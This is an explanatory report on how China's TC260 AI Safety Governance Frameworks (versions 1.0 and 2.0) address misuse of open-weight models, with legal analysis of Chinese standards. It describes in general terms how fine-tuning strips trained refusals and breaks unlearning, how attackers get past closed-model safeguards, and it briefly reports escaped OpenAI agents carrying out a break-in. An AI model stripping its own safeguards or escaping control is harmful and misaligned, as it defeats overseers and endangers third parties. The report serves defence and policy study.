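# How China's AI safety frameworks treat misuse of open-source models

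## Open weights, removable safeguards and who sets the rules in China

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese guidance document that lists the risks of artificial intelligence and recommends ways to reduce them. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body, published the first version in September 2024 and has published a new one each September since. Over the same period, Chinese companies have released many AI models that anyone can download and alter. The Chinese government has generally supported such releases, as Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

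The guidance is hard to reconcile with the releases. A company that offers a chatbot on its own website can monitor for abuse, block customers and correct mistakes quickly. Once people have downloaded the model, the company can do none of this for their copies, and they can remove the safeguards it built in.

### What a developer gives away with the weights

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists largely of numbers, often many billions, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs fit the training data. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as the part that captures what the model has learned, and the most expensive part to produce. Anyone who has the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model without asking its developer.

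An open-weight model has trained parameters that others can download, run and alter. The usual way to alter one is fine-tuning, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. Open weights have many harmless uses, such as letting a firm keep sensitive data on its own premises or letting researchers adapt a model to a language that the large developers neglect. They can also help defenders investigate cyberattacks. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to analyse a break-in by escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

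Chinese documents usually call these models "open-source" (开源), and so do many developers elsewhere. Strictly, open source means more. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition, asks a developer to release three things:

- the parameters
- the complete code for training and running the system
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

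Most models called open source are released without their training data and at least some of their code. This hardly matters for misuse, since the weights alone are enough for someone who wants to alter the model. It matters more for oversight, because outsiders cannot check a developer's claim to have kept dangerous material out of the training data if the developer publishes only the weights.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out. A repaired version helps only those who choose to install it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest because copies cross borders and nobody can recall them.

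A licence can forbid harmful uses, but someone has to enforce it. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some are trained into the model's weights. Developers have people rate the model's answers and train it towards those that score well, or they try to get harmful answers from it themselves and train it to refuse the requests that worked. The trained model then tends to refuse requests such as how to make a nerve agent.

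Other safeguards are part of the service through which people use the model. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an instalment of the International AI Safety Report, describes programs that flag suspicious requests, programs that block harmful answers, and monitors that log what happens. A company can also check who its customers are and suspend those who abuse the service. All of this runs on the company's servers and none of it is in the file of weights, so these safeguards are absent when someone runs the model alone, unless that person sets up new ones.

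Trained refusals are included in a model's released weights, but removing them takes little work. Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds to a request and leaves in place the knowledge it would need to answer. Someone who wants the answers therefore doesn't need to teach the model chemistry. They can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, the same kind of process that instilled them, using examples of harmful requests with full answers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sums up the research by calling this kind of safety behaviour shallow and cheaply reversible. The attacker may not even have to collect the examples, since, as Tse and colleagues note, the model will write them if prompted in the right way. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident.

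Researchers have also tried "unlearning", which is supposed to delete dangerous knowledge from a trained model, with poor results so far. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken state-of-the-art unlearning methods, which suggests that the methods hid the knowledge rather than removing it. Their assessment carries some weight because Concordia AI, a safety organisation with offices in Beijing and Singapore, wrote the document with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, which has a commercial reason to favour open releases. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) similarly concludes that no known method definitively prevents people from training open weights for harmful purposes. The paper also distinguishes carelessness from attack, and a method that only slows harmful fine-tuning may be worth having against accidents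 even if a determined attacker can get past it.

The risk depends partly on a model's size. The largest models take a lot of computing power and skill to run, and even more to fine-tune, and Tse and colleagues accept that the danger from frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) lies mainly with well-resourced actors. But this barrier protects less than it seems to, because someone has to remove a model's safeguards only once. A professional team can do that and publish the altered copy, which people without the same skills can then download. They still need hardware that can run it, which remains a real obstacle for the biggest models.

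Closed models are not secure either. Bengio and colleagues found in November 2025 that sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got past safeguards about half the time. Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models over the internet, which can override refusals. But a company that still holds its model can patch the weakness, withdraw the fine-tuning service or close the account. With open weights, the attack takes fewer resources and the developer cannot reverse it.

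### What still works after the download

A useful test for any measure against misuse is therefore whether it still works after someone has downloaded the weights. Three common measures perform quite differently on this test.

Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which Tse and colleagues call one of the most durable defences now available. A model that never learned how to enhance a pathogen has no hidden knowledge of it for a later user to recover. Tse and colleagues cite recent studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted hostile fine-tuning far better than models patched after training, and performed no worse on unrelated tasks. Filtering is not a complete defence, because a user can still give the model the missing documents, for instance by connecting it to a search tool, and the model may then work with them. Developers also cannot be sure of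 finding every dangerous text in such a large collection, and researchers have not established which content leads to which ability.

Bengio and colleagues think filtering training data may be more effective against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones like offensive text. They also point out that the coding skill customers pay for is the same skill an attacker wants for breaking into computers. A developer can remove virology papers and still have a product to sell, but can't as easily remove programming material. Fraud is probably even harder to prevent by filtering, since a convincing scam letter requires little beyond ordinary good writing.

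Trained refusals offer only partial protection once a model's weights are released. Because they are part of the weights, they still apply when someone downloads the official version and doesn't modify it. That covers many users, including some who have bad intentions but won't make the effort to remove the refusals. Refusals don't stop anyone who is willing to fine-tune the model or who finds a copy that someone else has already altered.

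Account monitoring does not work on downloaded models. A developer that offers the same model as a paid service and as a download can still monitor its paying customers, but it cannot see what other people do with the model on their own machines or trace misuse back to its source, so a careful criminal would presumably choose the download.

Tse and colleagues conclude that protection for open-weight models has to come from measures that take effect before release or that keep operating once copies have spread. Testing counts as the first kind only if a bad result can stop or delay a release, as when a developer finds a model too dangerous and withholds the weights.

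### Who writes the rules, and what they can compel

Sheehan and Singer describe the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. TC260, which writes technical standards, formally belongs to the standards system, and Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) names the Standardization Administration as the body that formed it. In practice, TC260 works closely with the CAC. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) credits the CAC with guiding the work, and Sheehan and Singer place TC260 under the CAC.

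They also place the third body, CNCERT/CC, there. It is the national computer emergency response centre, the kind of organisation that coordinates the response to attacks on a country's networks. It released the 2025 framework jointly with TC260, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework*.

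The drafting involves more than these three. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official release notice for the 2026 version, lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a CAC technical centre alongside research institutes and companies. The acknowledgements of the 2025 version include Alibaba and Huawei. Firms that later standards may bind therefore contribute to the text on which those standards are based.

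Chinese documents on AI differ greatly in legal force, and a TC260 framework is not a law. Legal force also doesn't determine whether a safeguard still works after someone downloads the model. The state could order every developer to monitor accounts, but this would not affect copies already in circulation. Non-binding advice that persuades a developer to filter its training data, however, affects every copy of the resulting model.

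Technical documents are at the bottom of the ladder. They give guidance and are not binding by themselves. They include the frameworks and the practice guides from TC260's secretariat. *网络安全标准实践指南* (姚, 郝 and colleagues, 2026), a draft guide on the safe use of AI, describes these practice guides as standards-related documents that spread knowledge of standards and offer practical direction. Technical documents can still matter a good deal as a preview of binding rules. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary risk guidance of the American standards institute NIST, and expect China to turn its version into binding standards and rules much faster.

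The next level up is the recommended national standard, which has the prefix GB/T and must pass a formal vote. According to SESEC, a European project that posts a standards expert to China, approval requires 75% participation, two-thirds in favour and no more than a quarter against. Under the *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017), which SESEC translated, the state only "encourages" companies to adopt recommended standards. However, Articles 27 and 36 require a company to disclose which standards it follows and make it civilly liable if its products or services do not meet them, so a voluntary standard becomes binding on a company that has publicly adopted it.

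The law reserves mandatory national standards, which carry the plain prefix GB, for matters such as health, the safety of life and property, and national security. Article 25 forbids making, selling, importing or supplying products or services that do not meet these standards. Under Article 37, violators face penalties set by other laws, including criminal liability if the violation amounts to a crime.

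AI has few standards of this rank so far. One, GB 45438-2025, covers the labelling of AI-generated content and took effect on 1 September 2025, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards*, a commercial guide. Another, on the safety of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision), was being drafted in September 2026, The Standard reported. The labelling standard shows that rank is of little help once a model's weights are released. A service provider can label every picture its servers produce, but Tse and colleagues observe that a person who runs the model at home can leave the label off.

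Under the wording of Article 25, a developer that publishes weights in China could plausibly count as supplying a product. The article is much harder to apply to someone who alters a downloaded copy for private use and doesn't share it. For exported products and services, Article 26 refers to the terms of the contract, but a foreigner who downloads a free model has agreed to a licence at most.

Laws and regulations are at the top of the hierarchy. A regulation can place duties directly on companies. The most relevant one is the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Özcan and colleagues read it as applying to both open and closed models, with a focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Laws come from the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, which passed the current Standardization Law in November 2017, according to NPC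 Observer's *Standardization Law of the People’s Republic of China*. Lower-ranking rules depend on these laws and regulations. For example, a mandatory standard sets out what a product must do, but the penalties for ignoring it come from laws on product quality, consumer protection, and import and export inspection.

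## The 2024 framework (version 1.0)

TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, during China's annual cybersecurity week, with an official English translation. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024) describes it as a response to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping put forward in October 2023. The framework covers AI in general, from self-driving cars to chatbots, and gives open-weight models very little space. The English text of *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (TC260, 2024) uses "open-source" once, in a recommendation, and "fine-tuning" once, in a warning that flawed models pass on their flaws. No clause deals with people who fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards, though several affect them indirectly.

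### Two classes of risk and a table of remedies

TC260 sorts risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from the models and algorithms, the training data, and the computing systems around them. Application risks come from how people use AI, such as for cyberattacks, crime, propaganda and discrimination. The official text has only these two classes, although Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says version 1.0 also includes "derivative" risks, such as job losses.

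Safeguard removal falls awkwardly between them. Changing a model's parameters belongs with the inherent risks, while using the changed model to plan a crime belongs with the applications. The framework never connects these two steps. It ends with a table that pairs each risk with numbered technical countermeasures, and these are the rows that matter most for misuse:

| Risk | Countermeasures in TC260's table |
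|---|---|
| Stealing and tampering, 3.1.1(d) | Secure development standards, 4.1.1(b) |
| Improper content and poisoning in training data, 3.1.2(b) | Five data measures, 4.1.2(b)–(f), including the exclusion of weapons data and compliance with export controls |
| Abuse for cyberattacks, 3.2.1(d) | Protection against tampering during operation, 4.2.1(a) |
| Security flaws passed on through model reuse, 3.2.1(e) | The same protection, plus a safeguard against leaking sensitive data, 4.2.1(a) and (b) |
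| Illegal and criminal activities, 3.2.2(b) | Limits on services and tracing of end use, 4.2.2(a) and (b) |
| Misuse of dual-use items and technologies, such as weapons, 3.2.2(c) | Limits on services and tracing of end use, 4.2.2(a) and (b) |

The table also has a column for broader governance measures, such as grading AI systems by risk, but it mostly assigns these to whole groups of risks.

### Tampering and model reuse

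The clause on "stealing and tampering" comes closest to describing what happens to an open-weight model. TC260 warns that others may steal or modify a model's parameters, or plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave). The clause lists the resulting harms as infringement of intellectual property, leaked business secrets, unreliable reasoning, wrong decisions and operational breakdowns. All of these harm the company that owns the model or people who rely on it.

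Removing a model's safeguards usually causes none of the harms listed in the tampering clause. A developer that publishes its weights has already given up their secrecy, and its licence may well allow users to change them. The person who removes the refusals gets a model that works as they want. The harm falls on third parties, such as the targets of a fraud, whom the clause doesn't mention.

The matching countermeasure, 4.1.1(b), is to use secure development standards to eliminate security flaws and improve robustness. Fixing a flaw before release helps everyone who downloads the model afterwards. One could stretch "robustness" to include resistance to hostile fine-tuning, since TC260 uses the word partly for resistance to malicious interference. Even under this reading, developers would have no reliable way to comply, because no known method definitively prevents such fine-tuning.

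In clause 3.2.1(e), TC260 warns that security flaws in a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers often fine-tune to build products, will carry over to the models built on it. This is a real problem with open-weight models, since one popular release can become the basis for many products. But TC260 is describing accidental harm, in which a careless developer's mistakes affect honest developers downstream. Safeguard removal differs because someone downstream deliberately makes the model dangerous, even though it may have been sound when it was released.

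The countermeasures in the table don't do much even about accidental flaws. Protecting a model from tampering while it runs won't repair a defect it already had, and neither will a filter that stops it from revealing personal information. Elsewhere in the framework, TC260 gives more useful advice. It wants developers and service providers to share information about vulnerabilities, and service providers to trace responsibility back through every model they build on. These measures can work for open-weight models if the firms downstream cooperate. TC260 also recommends that companies be able to roll back commercial versions to an earlier one, which a company can ensure only on its own servers.

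### Cyberattacks, crime and weapons

In version 1.0, TC260 lists ways AI can help with cyberattacks, including finding vulnerabilities, cracking passwords, and writing malicious code and phishing emails. It also says AI can teach criminal techniques and greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, acquire and use missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. TC260 does not exempt open models from any of these warnings.

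The only technical countermeasure the table lists for cyberattacks is 4.2.1(a), a mechanism to stop others from interfering or tampering with a model "during operation" so that its outputs stay reliable. This is poorly suited to preventing misuse even of closed models, because a criminal can get a phishing email from a chatbot without tampering with it, and reliable outputs help him. If he runs a downloaded model himself, he is its operator, so the mechanism would at most protect his copy from interference by others.

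For crime and weapons, TC260 recommends two measures that fit the risk better. Under 4.2.2(a), AI systems should offer services only within a preset scope suited to the user's actual situation, and should drop features that people might abuse. Under 4.2.2(b), those responsible should get better at tracing what people ultimately use AI systems for, to prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction. A company with a hosted chatbot can do both, for example by declining chemistry questions in a travel-booking tool and investigating a customer who keeps asking about nerve agents.

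Both measures depend on an operator between the model and the user, so they don't apply to someone who runs the weights on their own computer. The advice to cut features is about services, and a feature that a company has switched off on its website may still be present in the weights. A developer could prevent this by removing a dangerous ability from the model before release.

Much of the guidance for service providers likewise doesn't apply to private use. TC260 tells providers to monitor risks in real time, report incidents to the authorities, and reserve the right in their contracts to end a service when they detect abuse. A firm that downloads an open-weight model and builds a public chatbot on it could follow all of this advice.

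*AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's newsletter, concluded soon after the release that the technical measures "largely lack provisions targeted at these frontier risks", meaning misuse for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. This is slightly overstated, because the weapons clauses include measures that the operator of a closed model can take. For downloaded models the criticism is nearly right, with a clause about training data as the main exception.

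### Keeping weapons data out of training

Under clause 4.1.2(c), developers should select training data strictly and exclude sensitive data in high-risk fields such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This is the technical measure in version 1.0 most likely to work after a model is downloaded, because it affects what information the model contains. But TC260 doesn't present it as a safeguard for downloaded models. The clause is listed among the data measures, and the table pairs it with improper training content and data leakage, but not with weapons misuse. TC260 may have been thinking more about models that reveal secrets than about people who alter models.

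The best direct evidence for the measure comes from an experiment by EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and the UK AI Security Institute. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They compiled a list of terms linked to biological threats, and their strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the main training collection. A less strict version passed some of these documents to a second program, which kept those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

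The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Earlier techniques had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

This strongly supports the idea behind 4.1.2(c), but the models were small and the researchers had not tried to make them competitive. The tests were also an indirect measure of dangerous knowledge. They used multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological threats, which don't show whether someone could make a weapon. The attack used 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the text used in the original training, so a well-funded group could use more.

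Filtering also doesn't stop a user from giving the model the missing documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that scrambling the model's internal processing of harmful material helped against this, but none of the defences they tested withstood a combination of fine-tuning and supplied documents.

It is uncertain whether filtering works as well on much larger models. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), larger models that learn more from each example may need more thorough filtering, and models might pick up dangerous abilities from harmless-looking text. However, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced unwanted abilities more in larger models, although the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters.

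The same paper points out that developers of biological models already rely on filtering. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include humans, other animals and plants) out of its training data. For such a model, "sensitive data" in TC260's clause would mean genetic sequences as well as documents about weapons, though the framework doesn't define the term.

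The clause is also narrower than the list of risks. Its examples include weapons and missiles but not hacking, which would be much harder to filter out. A developer that builds on someone else's open-weight model can't fully comply, because it can filter the data it adds but not the data the base model was already trained on.

Still, the data filtering TC260 asked for was feasible. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading AI laboratories include basic data filtering in their safety work. But version 1.0 sets no test of whether a finished model lacks knowledge of weapons, and it doesn't ask developers to publish how they filtered their data.

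### Open source as a remedy, and the export clause

The framework presents open source as a remedy for supply disruption, a different risk from misuse. In 3.1.3(c), TC260 warns that "certain countries" may use technology barriers and export restrictions to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. It names no country, but the United States had imposed two rounds of controls on advanced computing, in October 2022 and October 2023. In clause 5.5, TC260 responds by recommending that AI technologies be available to the public on open-source terms, along with joint development of chips and software and a more varied set of suppliers. Open-source software is much harder for a foreign government to cut off than chips, because anyone may copy it.

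The same freedom to copy also lets people remove safeguards, and clause 5.5 has no condition addressing this. TC260 doesn't suggest that developers test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it openly, or withhold the most capable models. However, the phrase "AI technologies" could refer mainly to programming tools, in which case TC260 may not have been thinking about weights at all.

Under clause 4.1.2(f), by contrast, anyone who provides AI models and algorithms abroad should comply with export control requirements. The clause only refers to existing rules. *AI 企业出海（三）* (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, describes two sets of these rules. One requires a licence from the provincial commerce authorities for technologies in a catalogue of restricted exports, and the other controls dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.

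The lawyers connect generative AI with the catalogue entries on personalised recommendation technology and certain supercomputer technologies. None of these entries names model weights, but the lawyers warn that giving a foreign company the weights of a model trained in China could count as exporting technology. In their experience, regulators increasingly look at whether a technical capability has moved abroad, and less at whether a physical carrier has crossed the border.

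On that test, a free download would seem to qualify, since it gives people abroad full use of the model. But 刘 and colleagues discuss licensing deals, foreign deployments, relocated teams and takeovers, and don't say how the rules apply when a company publishes weights for everyone. TC260 doesn't say either. In version 1.0 it encourages developers to open their technology and reminds them about export controls, but doesn't explain how to reconcile the two. In October 2026 China proposed export controls specifically for AI models.

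An export rule could protect against misuse only by stopping or delaying publication, and it isn't designed to stop someone inside China from altering a model. TC260's table lists the export clause as a remedy for bad training data and doesn't link it to misuse.

### The person who removes the safeguards

Version 1.0 contains guidelines for developers, service providers, users in key sectors and general users. Someone who removes a model's refusals and offers the model to the public would presumably count as a service provider, and someone who publishes the altered weights might count as a developer. Someone who keeps the altered copy for personal use is a general user. TC260 advises general users to choose reputable products, read the terms, protect their personal information, and watch for cyberattacks and for addiction in children. TC260 treats them as people who need protection and never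 asks them to leave a model's safeguards in place.

Developers could do more before release, and the framework recommends some relevant measures. TC260 asks them to run regular safety tests and write detailed reports with plans for improvement. It also recommends registering AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity, with safety requirements that begin at the design stage. Registration could in principle apply to an open-weight model before anyone downloads it, because it would depend on what the system can do. But TC260 gives no threshold. It doesn't ask developers to test a model with its refusals removed, and it doesn't say that a bad result should prevent release.

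Websites that host models could also help by taking down altered copies. Clause 4.1.3(b) covers platforms that gather many AI models, which could include these sites, but it calls only for protecting the models from attacks on the platform. It doesn't mention hosted models that are themselves dangerous.

The framework therefore implies that nobody should use AI to build weapons or commit crimes, whether or not they have altered the model, but it does not address the alteration itself. Sheehan and Singer call the 2025 version the first authoritative discussion of the risks of open weights, which supports this reading. TC260 wrote in version 1.0 that control measures would need continuous updating as the technology changed. By January 2025 it had drafted a plan of the technical standards needed to implement the framework.

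## The 2025 framework (version 2.0)

TC260 and CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, during that year's cybersecurity week. It has the same overall structure as version 1.0 and covers nearly thirty risks, by Sheehan and Singer's count. TC260 now warns about open models by name, saying that a flaw in one can spread to everything built on it and that open models make it easier for criminals to train harmful ones. Its recommended countermeasure deals only with the flaws.

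### Why TC260 revised the framework

According to the CAC's announcement, translated by Geopolitechs, CNCERT/CC brought together AI institutions, research institutes and companies to write the framework under the CAC's guidance, as a technical document of TC260. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, an article for the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, writes more simply that the Chinese government drafted it with these partners. Readers in China may therefore take it for government policy, though it is not binding.

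The preface attributes the revision to progress in AI that had been "beyond expectation". China Daily (2025) reports two of the preface's examples. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had made AI much more capable. Developers had also open-sourced efficient, lightweight models, which made AI systems much easier to deploy.

A lightweight model costs less to fine-tune and may run on an ordinary computer. This helps schools and small clinics, but it also makes misuse easier for people who lack the hardware to run the largest models. Small models tend to know less and make more mistakes, so this easier access probably matters more for fraud and phishing than for weapons.

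### Two risks and one countermeasure

Flaw propagation occurs when a base model's defects pass to the models and products built on it. Suppose a popular open-weight model tends to write login code with a security hole. A software firm fine-tunes the model into a coding assistant, its customers use the assistant to build websites, and hundreds of those sites end up with the same hole, even though nobody intended harm. TC260 warns that such defects can grow as well as spread.

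TC260 also warns that open-source foundation models will make it "easier for criminals to train ...". A criminal could remove a model's refusals, or train it on new material, such as a collection of successful scam messages, to make it better at a particular crime. In both cases, starting from a model that someone else paid to train saves the criminal most of the cost.

TC260's technical countermeasure is to strengthen assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying, although they consider it significant that TC260 acknowledged the misuse of open models at all.

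The countermeasure is a reasonable but incomplete answer to flaw propagation. Developers can look for flaws before release, and downstream firms have a commercial reason to run their own checks before building a product. But assessment doesn't fix the flaws it finds, and a repair made after release still has to reach every downstream firm.

Assessing flaws does little about malicious models. The base model may have had no defect, and the criminal who alters it has no reason to report the result. Developers could usefully test how easily fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, since weak refusals are arguably a security flaw. But this test goes beyond the wording of the clause, and most open-weight models would probably fail it with present techniques. TC260 doesn't say what a developer should do if its model fails. The developer could delay the release, publish a warning or carry on as planned,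 and still claim to have strengthened its assessment.

Chinese researchers were already working on more direct countermeasures. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes a method from South China University of Technology that trains a model to answer harmful requests with harmless, irrelevant text. For example, the model might respond to a question about building a bomb by explaining how to make coffee. If an attacker then fine-tunes the model to give harmful answers, its general ability to follow instructions breaks down, making it of little use to the attacker. The researchers found that this method worked better than other approaches on several benchmarks.

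A team from Peking University and Tsinghua University tried to erase harmful knowledge instead. Their method changes the model's internal processing through operations they describe as irreversible, so that retraining should not recover the knowledge. In tests on questions about natural science and hazardous subjects, it did better than the alternatives.

Both sets of results come from the people who invented the methods, and fine-tuning has quickly undone earlier attempts at unlearning. TC260 therefore had no proven technique to recommend. It could still have asked model developers to measure how well their models resist hostile fine-tuning, which would have given developers a reason to improve these methods.

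### Weapons knowledge and emergency switches

In version 2.0, TC260 also discusses weapons more fully, warning of losing control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Sheehan and Singer say this is perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that AI training inevitably takes in knowledge with both peaceful and military uses.

TC260 is concerned that extremists and terrorists could obtain this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents and passes them to the model to use in its answer. One of its countermeasures is to exclude sensitive data about these weapons from training, as version 1.0 recommended. This doesn't address the danger very well, because retrieval can supply what the developer left out, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models. A terrorist would still have to find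 the right documents, and a model that had never learned the subject might make poorer use of them.

TC260 suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations involving AI systems that escape human control. A company can build these controls into a service it runs, but they would not work on copies of the model that people have downloaded.

### Guidance for each stage of a model's life

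The safety guidelines in version 1.0 had separate advice for developers, service providers and users. In version 2.0, the drafters arranged them by the stages of an AI system's life. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes this as a way to leave fewer gaps, because the advice follows the order in which companies actually make and sell AI products. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures across four stages and gives examples from each:

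| Stage | Example | Effect on downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | A way to return to an earlier version | The developer can publish the earlier version again but can't replace the copies people have |
| Deployment | Checking third-party tools for vulnerabilities | Protects a firm that does the checks, but doesn't prevent deliberate misuse |
| Operation | Logging and watermarking (marking output as AI-generated) | The person running the copy can turn both off |
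| Use | Advice against entering sensitive data or relying on AI too much | Protects the user, but not the people the user may want to harm |

These measures suit a company that develops a model and then runs it as a service. When a developer releases open weights, it may carry out only the first stage and leave the other three to strangers. The four stages do not include publishing the weights, although that is the developer's last chance to keep a dangerous model out of circulation.

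Geopolitechs also lists open-source and supply-chain security among the governance measures in version 2.0. Supply-chain security usually means checking the outside components that go into a product. These checks may find flaws or a planted backdoor, which would help a company that builds on someone else's open-weight model. But criminals can use the same components, and they also benefit when those components are sound.

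Other governance measures might contribute more. Shared risk databases could help websites recognise and take down altered models, if their operators chose to record those models. TC260 also calls for an AI safety assessment system. Testing before release could influence whether a developer publishes a model, but Sheehan and Singer point out that the science of measuring AI risks is still immature, in China and elsewhere.

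### Five levels of risk

TC260 had already proposed grading AI systems in version 1.0. Version 2.0 adds a method for grading risks, so that regulators and companies can apply stricter measures where the danger is greater. SESEC gives the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

The grade depends on three factors: the AI system's level of intelligence (roughly, how capable it is), its application (what people use it for), and its scale (how widely they use it). Sheehan and Singer find the grading system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". TC260 leaves each sector's regulators to adapt it.

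The factors are fairly easy to apply to an AI service with a known purpose. A hospital that uses a chatbot to book appointments knows what the chatbot can do, what it is for and how many patients use it. If the hospital later uses it to recommend treatments, the application changes and the risk presumably rises, even if the model is the same.

A freely downloadable model is much harder to grade. Suppose a company plans to publish one that can write software, answer university-level chemistry questions and run on a single powerful desktop computer.

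The company can test the model's level of intelligence. Later fine-tuning or connections to other tools may make the results outdated, but the company can try both before the release to see how much difference they make. It can also remove the refusals from a test copy to find out what the model knows.

A company that releases an open-source model can't find out the application in the same way. A language school might use the model to correct essays, a hospital to summarise patient records and a gang to write phishing emails. All three have the same file, but the school's use might deserve a low grade and the others a much higher one. The licence lists the uses the company allows but doesn't show how people actually use the model.

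It cannot measure the scale either. The hosting website's download count doesn't show how many people use the model, because one download may come from a student who never opens the file and another from a firm with a million customers. The count also omits copies that people share elsewhere, including altered ones.

The company therefore has good information about only one of the three factors. If it graded the model by intended use, a model meant for homework would be rated low risk however much information about explosives it could provide. Grading by the worst use the company could imagine would put most capable general-purpose models near the top of the risk scale, and the grades would no longer help anyone decide between them.

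TC260 could leave the grading to whoever uses the model, which is probably closest to what it intends, since it wants sector regulators to adapt the system. A hospital could then grade its own application, and the health authorities could check the result, but a criminal gang would not grade itself. For grading to help against misuse, it would have to depend mainly on what the model can do with its refusals removed, and a high enough grade would have to delay or prevent the model's release.

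### How new the warning was

TC260 warned in 2024 that flaws in a foundation model carry over to the models built on it. That warning applies to open-weight base models, though TC260 didn't say so, and it already covers much of what the 2025 text says about flaw propagation. Version 2.0, which Sheehan and Singer call "the first authoritative discussion of risks from models with open weights", is more explicit about open-source models and adds that defects can grow as they spread.

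The warning about malicious models is more plausibly new, because version 1.0 did not cover criminals who retrain a model its developer has released. Sheehan and Singer's claim is therefore convincing for deliberate misuse but slightly overstated for accidental flaws. "Authoritative" is also fair, because the regulator took part in the work.

Experts outside TC260 raised similar concerns at about the same time. According to Concordia AI, Chinese legal and industry specialists writing in *Science* mentioned possible "extreme risks" from the misuse of open-source models and recommended a more cautious approach to frontier models. They included the lead drafters of two proposals for an AI law, as well as people from Alibaba and DeepSeek, which both publish open-weight models.

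### A domestic or an international audience

The intended audience matters because a document written for Chinese regulators and companies is more likely to lead to enforceable standards than one written for foreign governments, which may be mostly diplomacy. Such standards could change what a Chinese developer does before it publishes a model, which would affect copies downloaded in any country. Diplomatic statements could at most encourage other governments to deal with people who misuse those copies.

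Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 is mainly for a domestic audience. Their best evidence is that the first version had already led to Chinese technical standards. They also note that China presented the framework at its own cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations General Assembly, which met the week after the release. China used the UN meetings to launch the "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative", which they describe as a relatively vague call for other countries to follow China in spreading AI through their economies.

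A good deal of evidence suggests that the frameworks were also meant for an international audience. Both versions came with official English translations. In the introduction to version 1.0, TC260 wrote that it wanted to promote consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and others. According to Geopolitechs, version 2.0 goes further and calls for global rules through the UN, APEC, the G20, BRICS and similar bodies. In China Daily's coverage, a CNCERT/CC official spoke of a cross-border governance model, and an expert said that China was aligning itself further with international norms.

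Sheehan and Singer consider some of this and suggest that China wants to lead by example without preparing a specific international agreement. Their reading seems right, because TC260 followed the framework with work on Chinese standards. But the framework can address both domestic and foreign audiences. A Chinese developer whose models are popular abroad might have to follow a Chinese standard at home while Chinese diplomats recommend the same approach to other countries.

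### From the framework to standards

TC260 began this work before it revised the framework. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, it published a draft for comment, "AI Safety Standards System (V1.0)". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes the draft as a map of 24 current and future standards. Some standards on misuse for cyberattacks were already approved or in development. TC260 also planned standards on risk assessment, test benchmarks, AI agents and loss of control.

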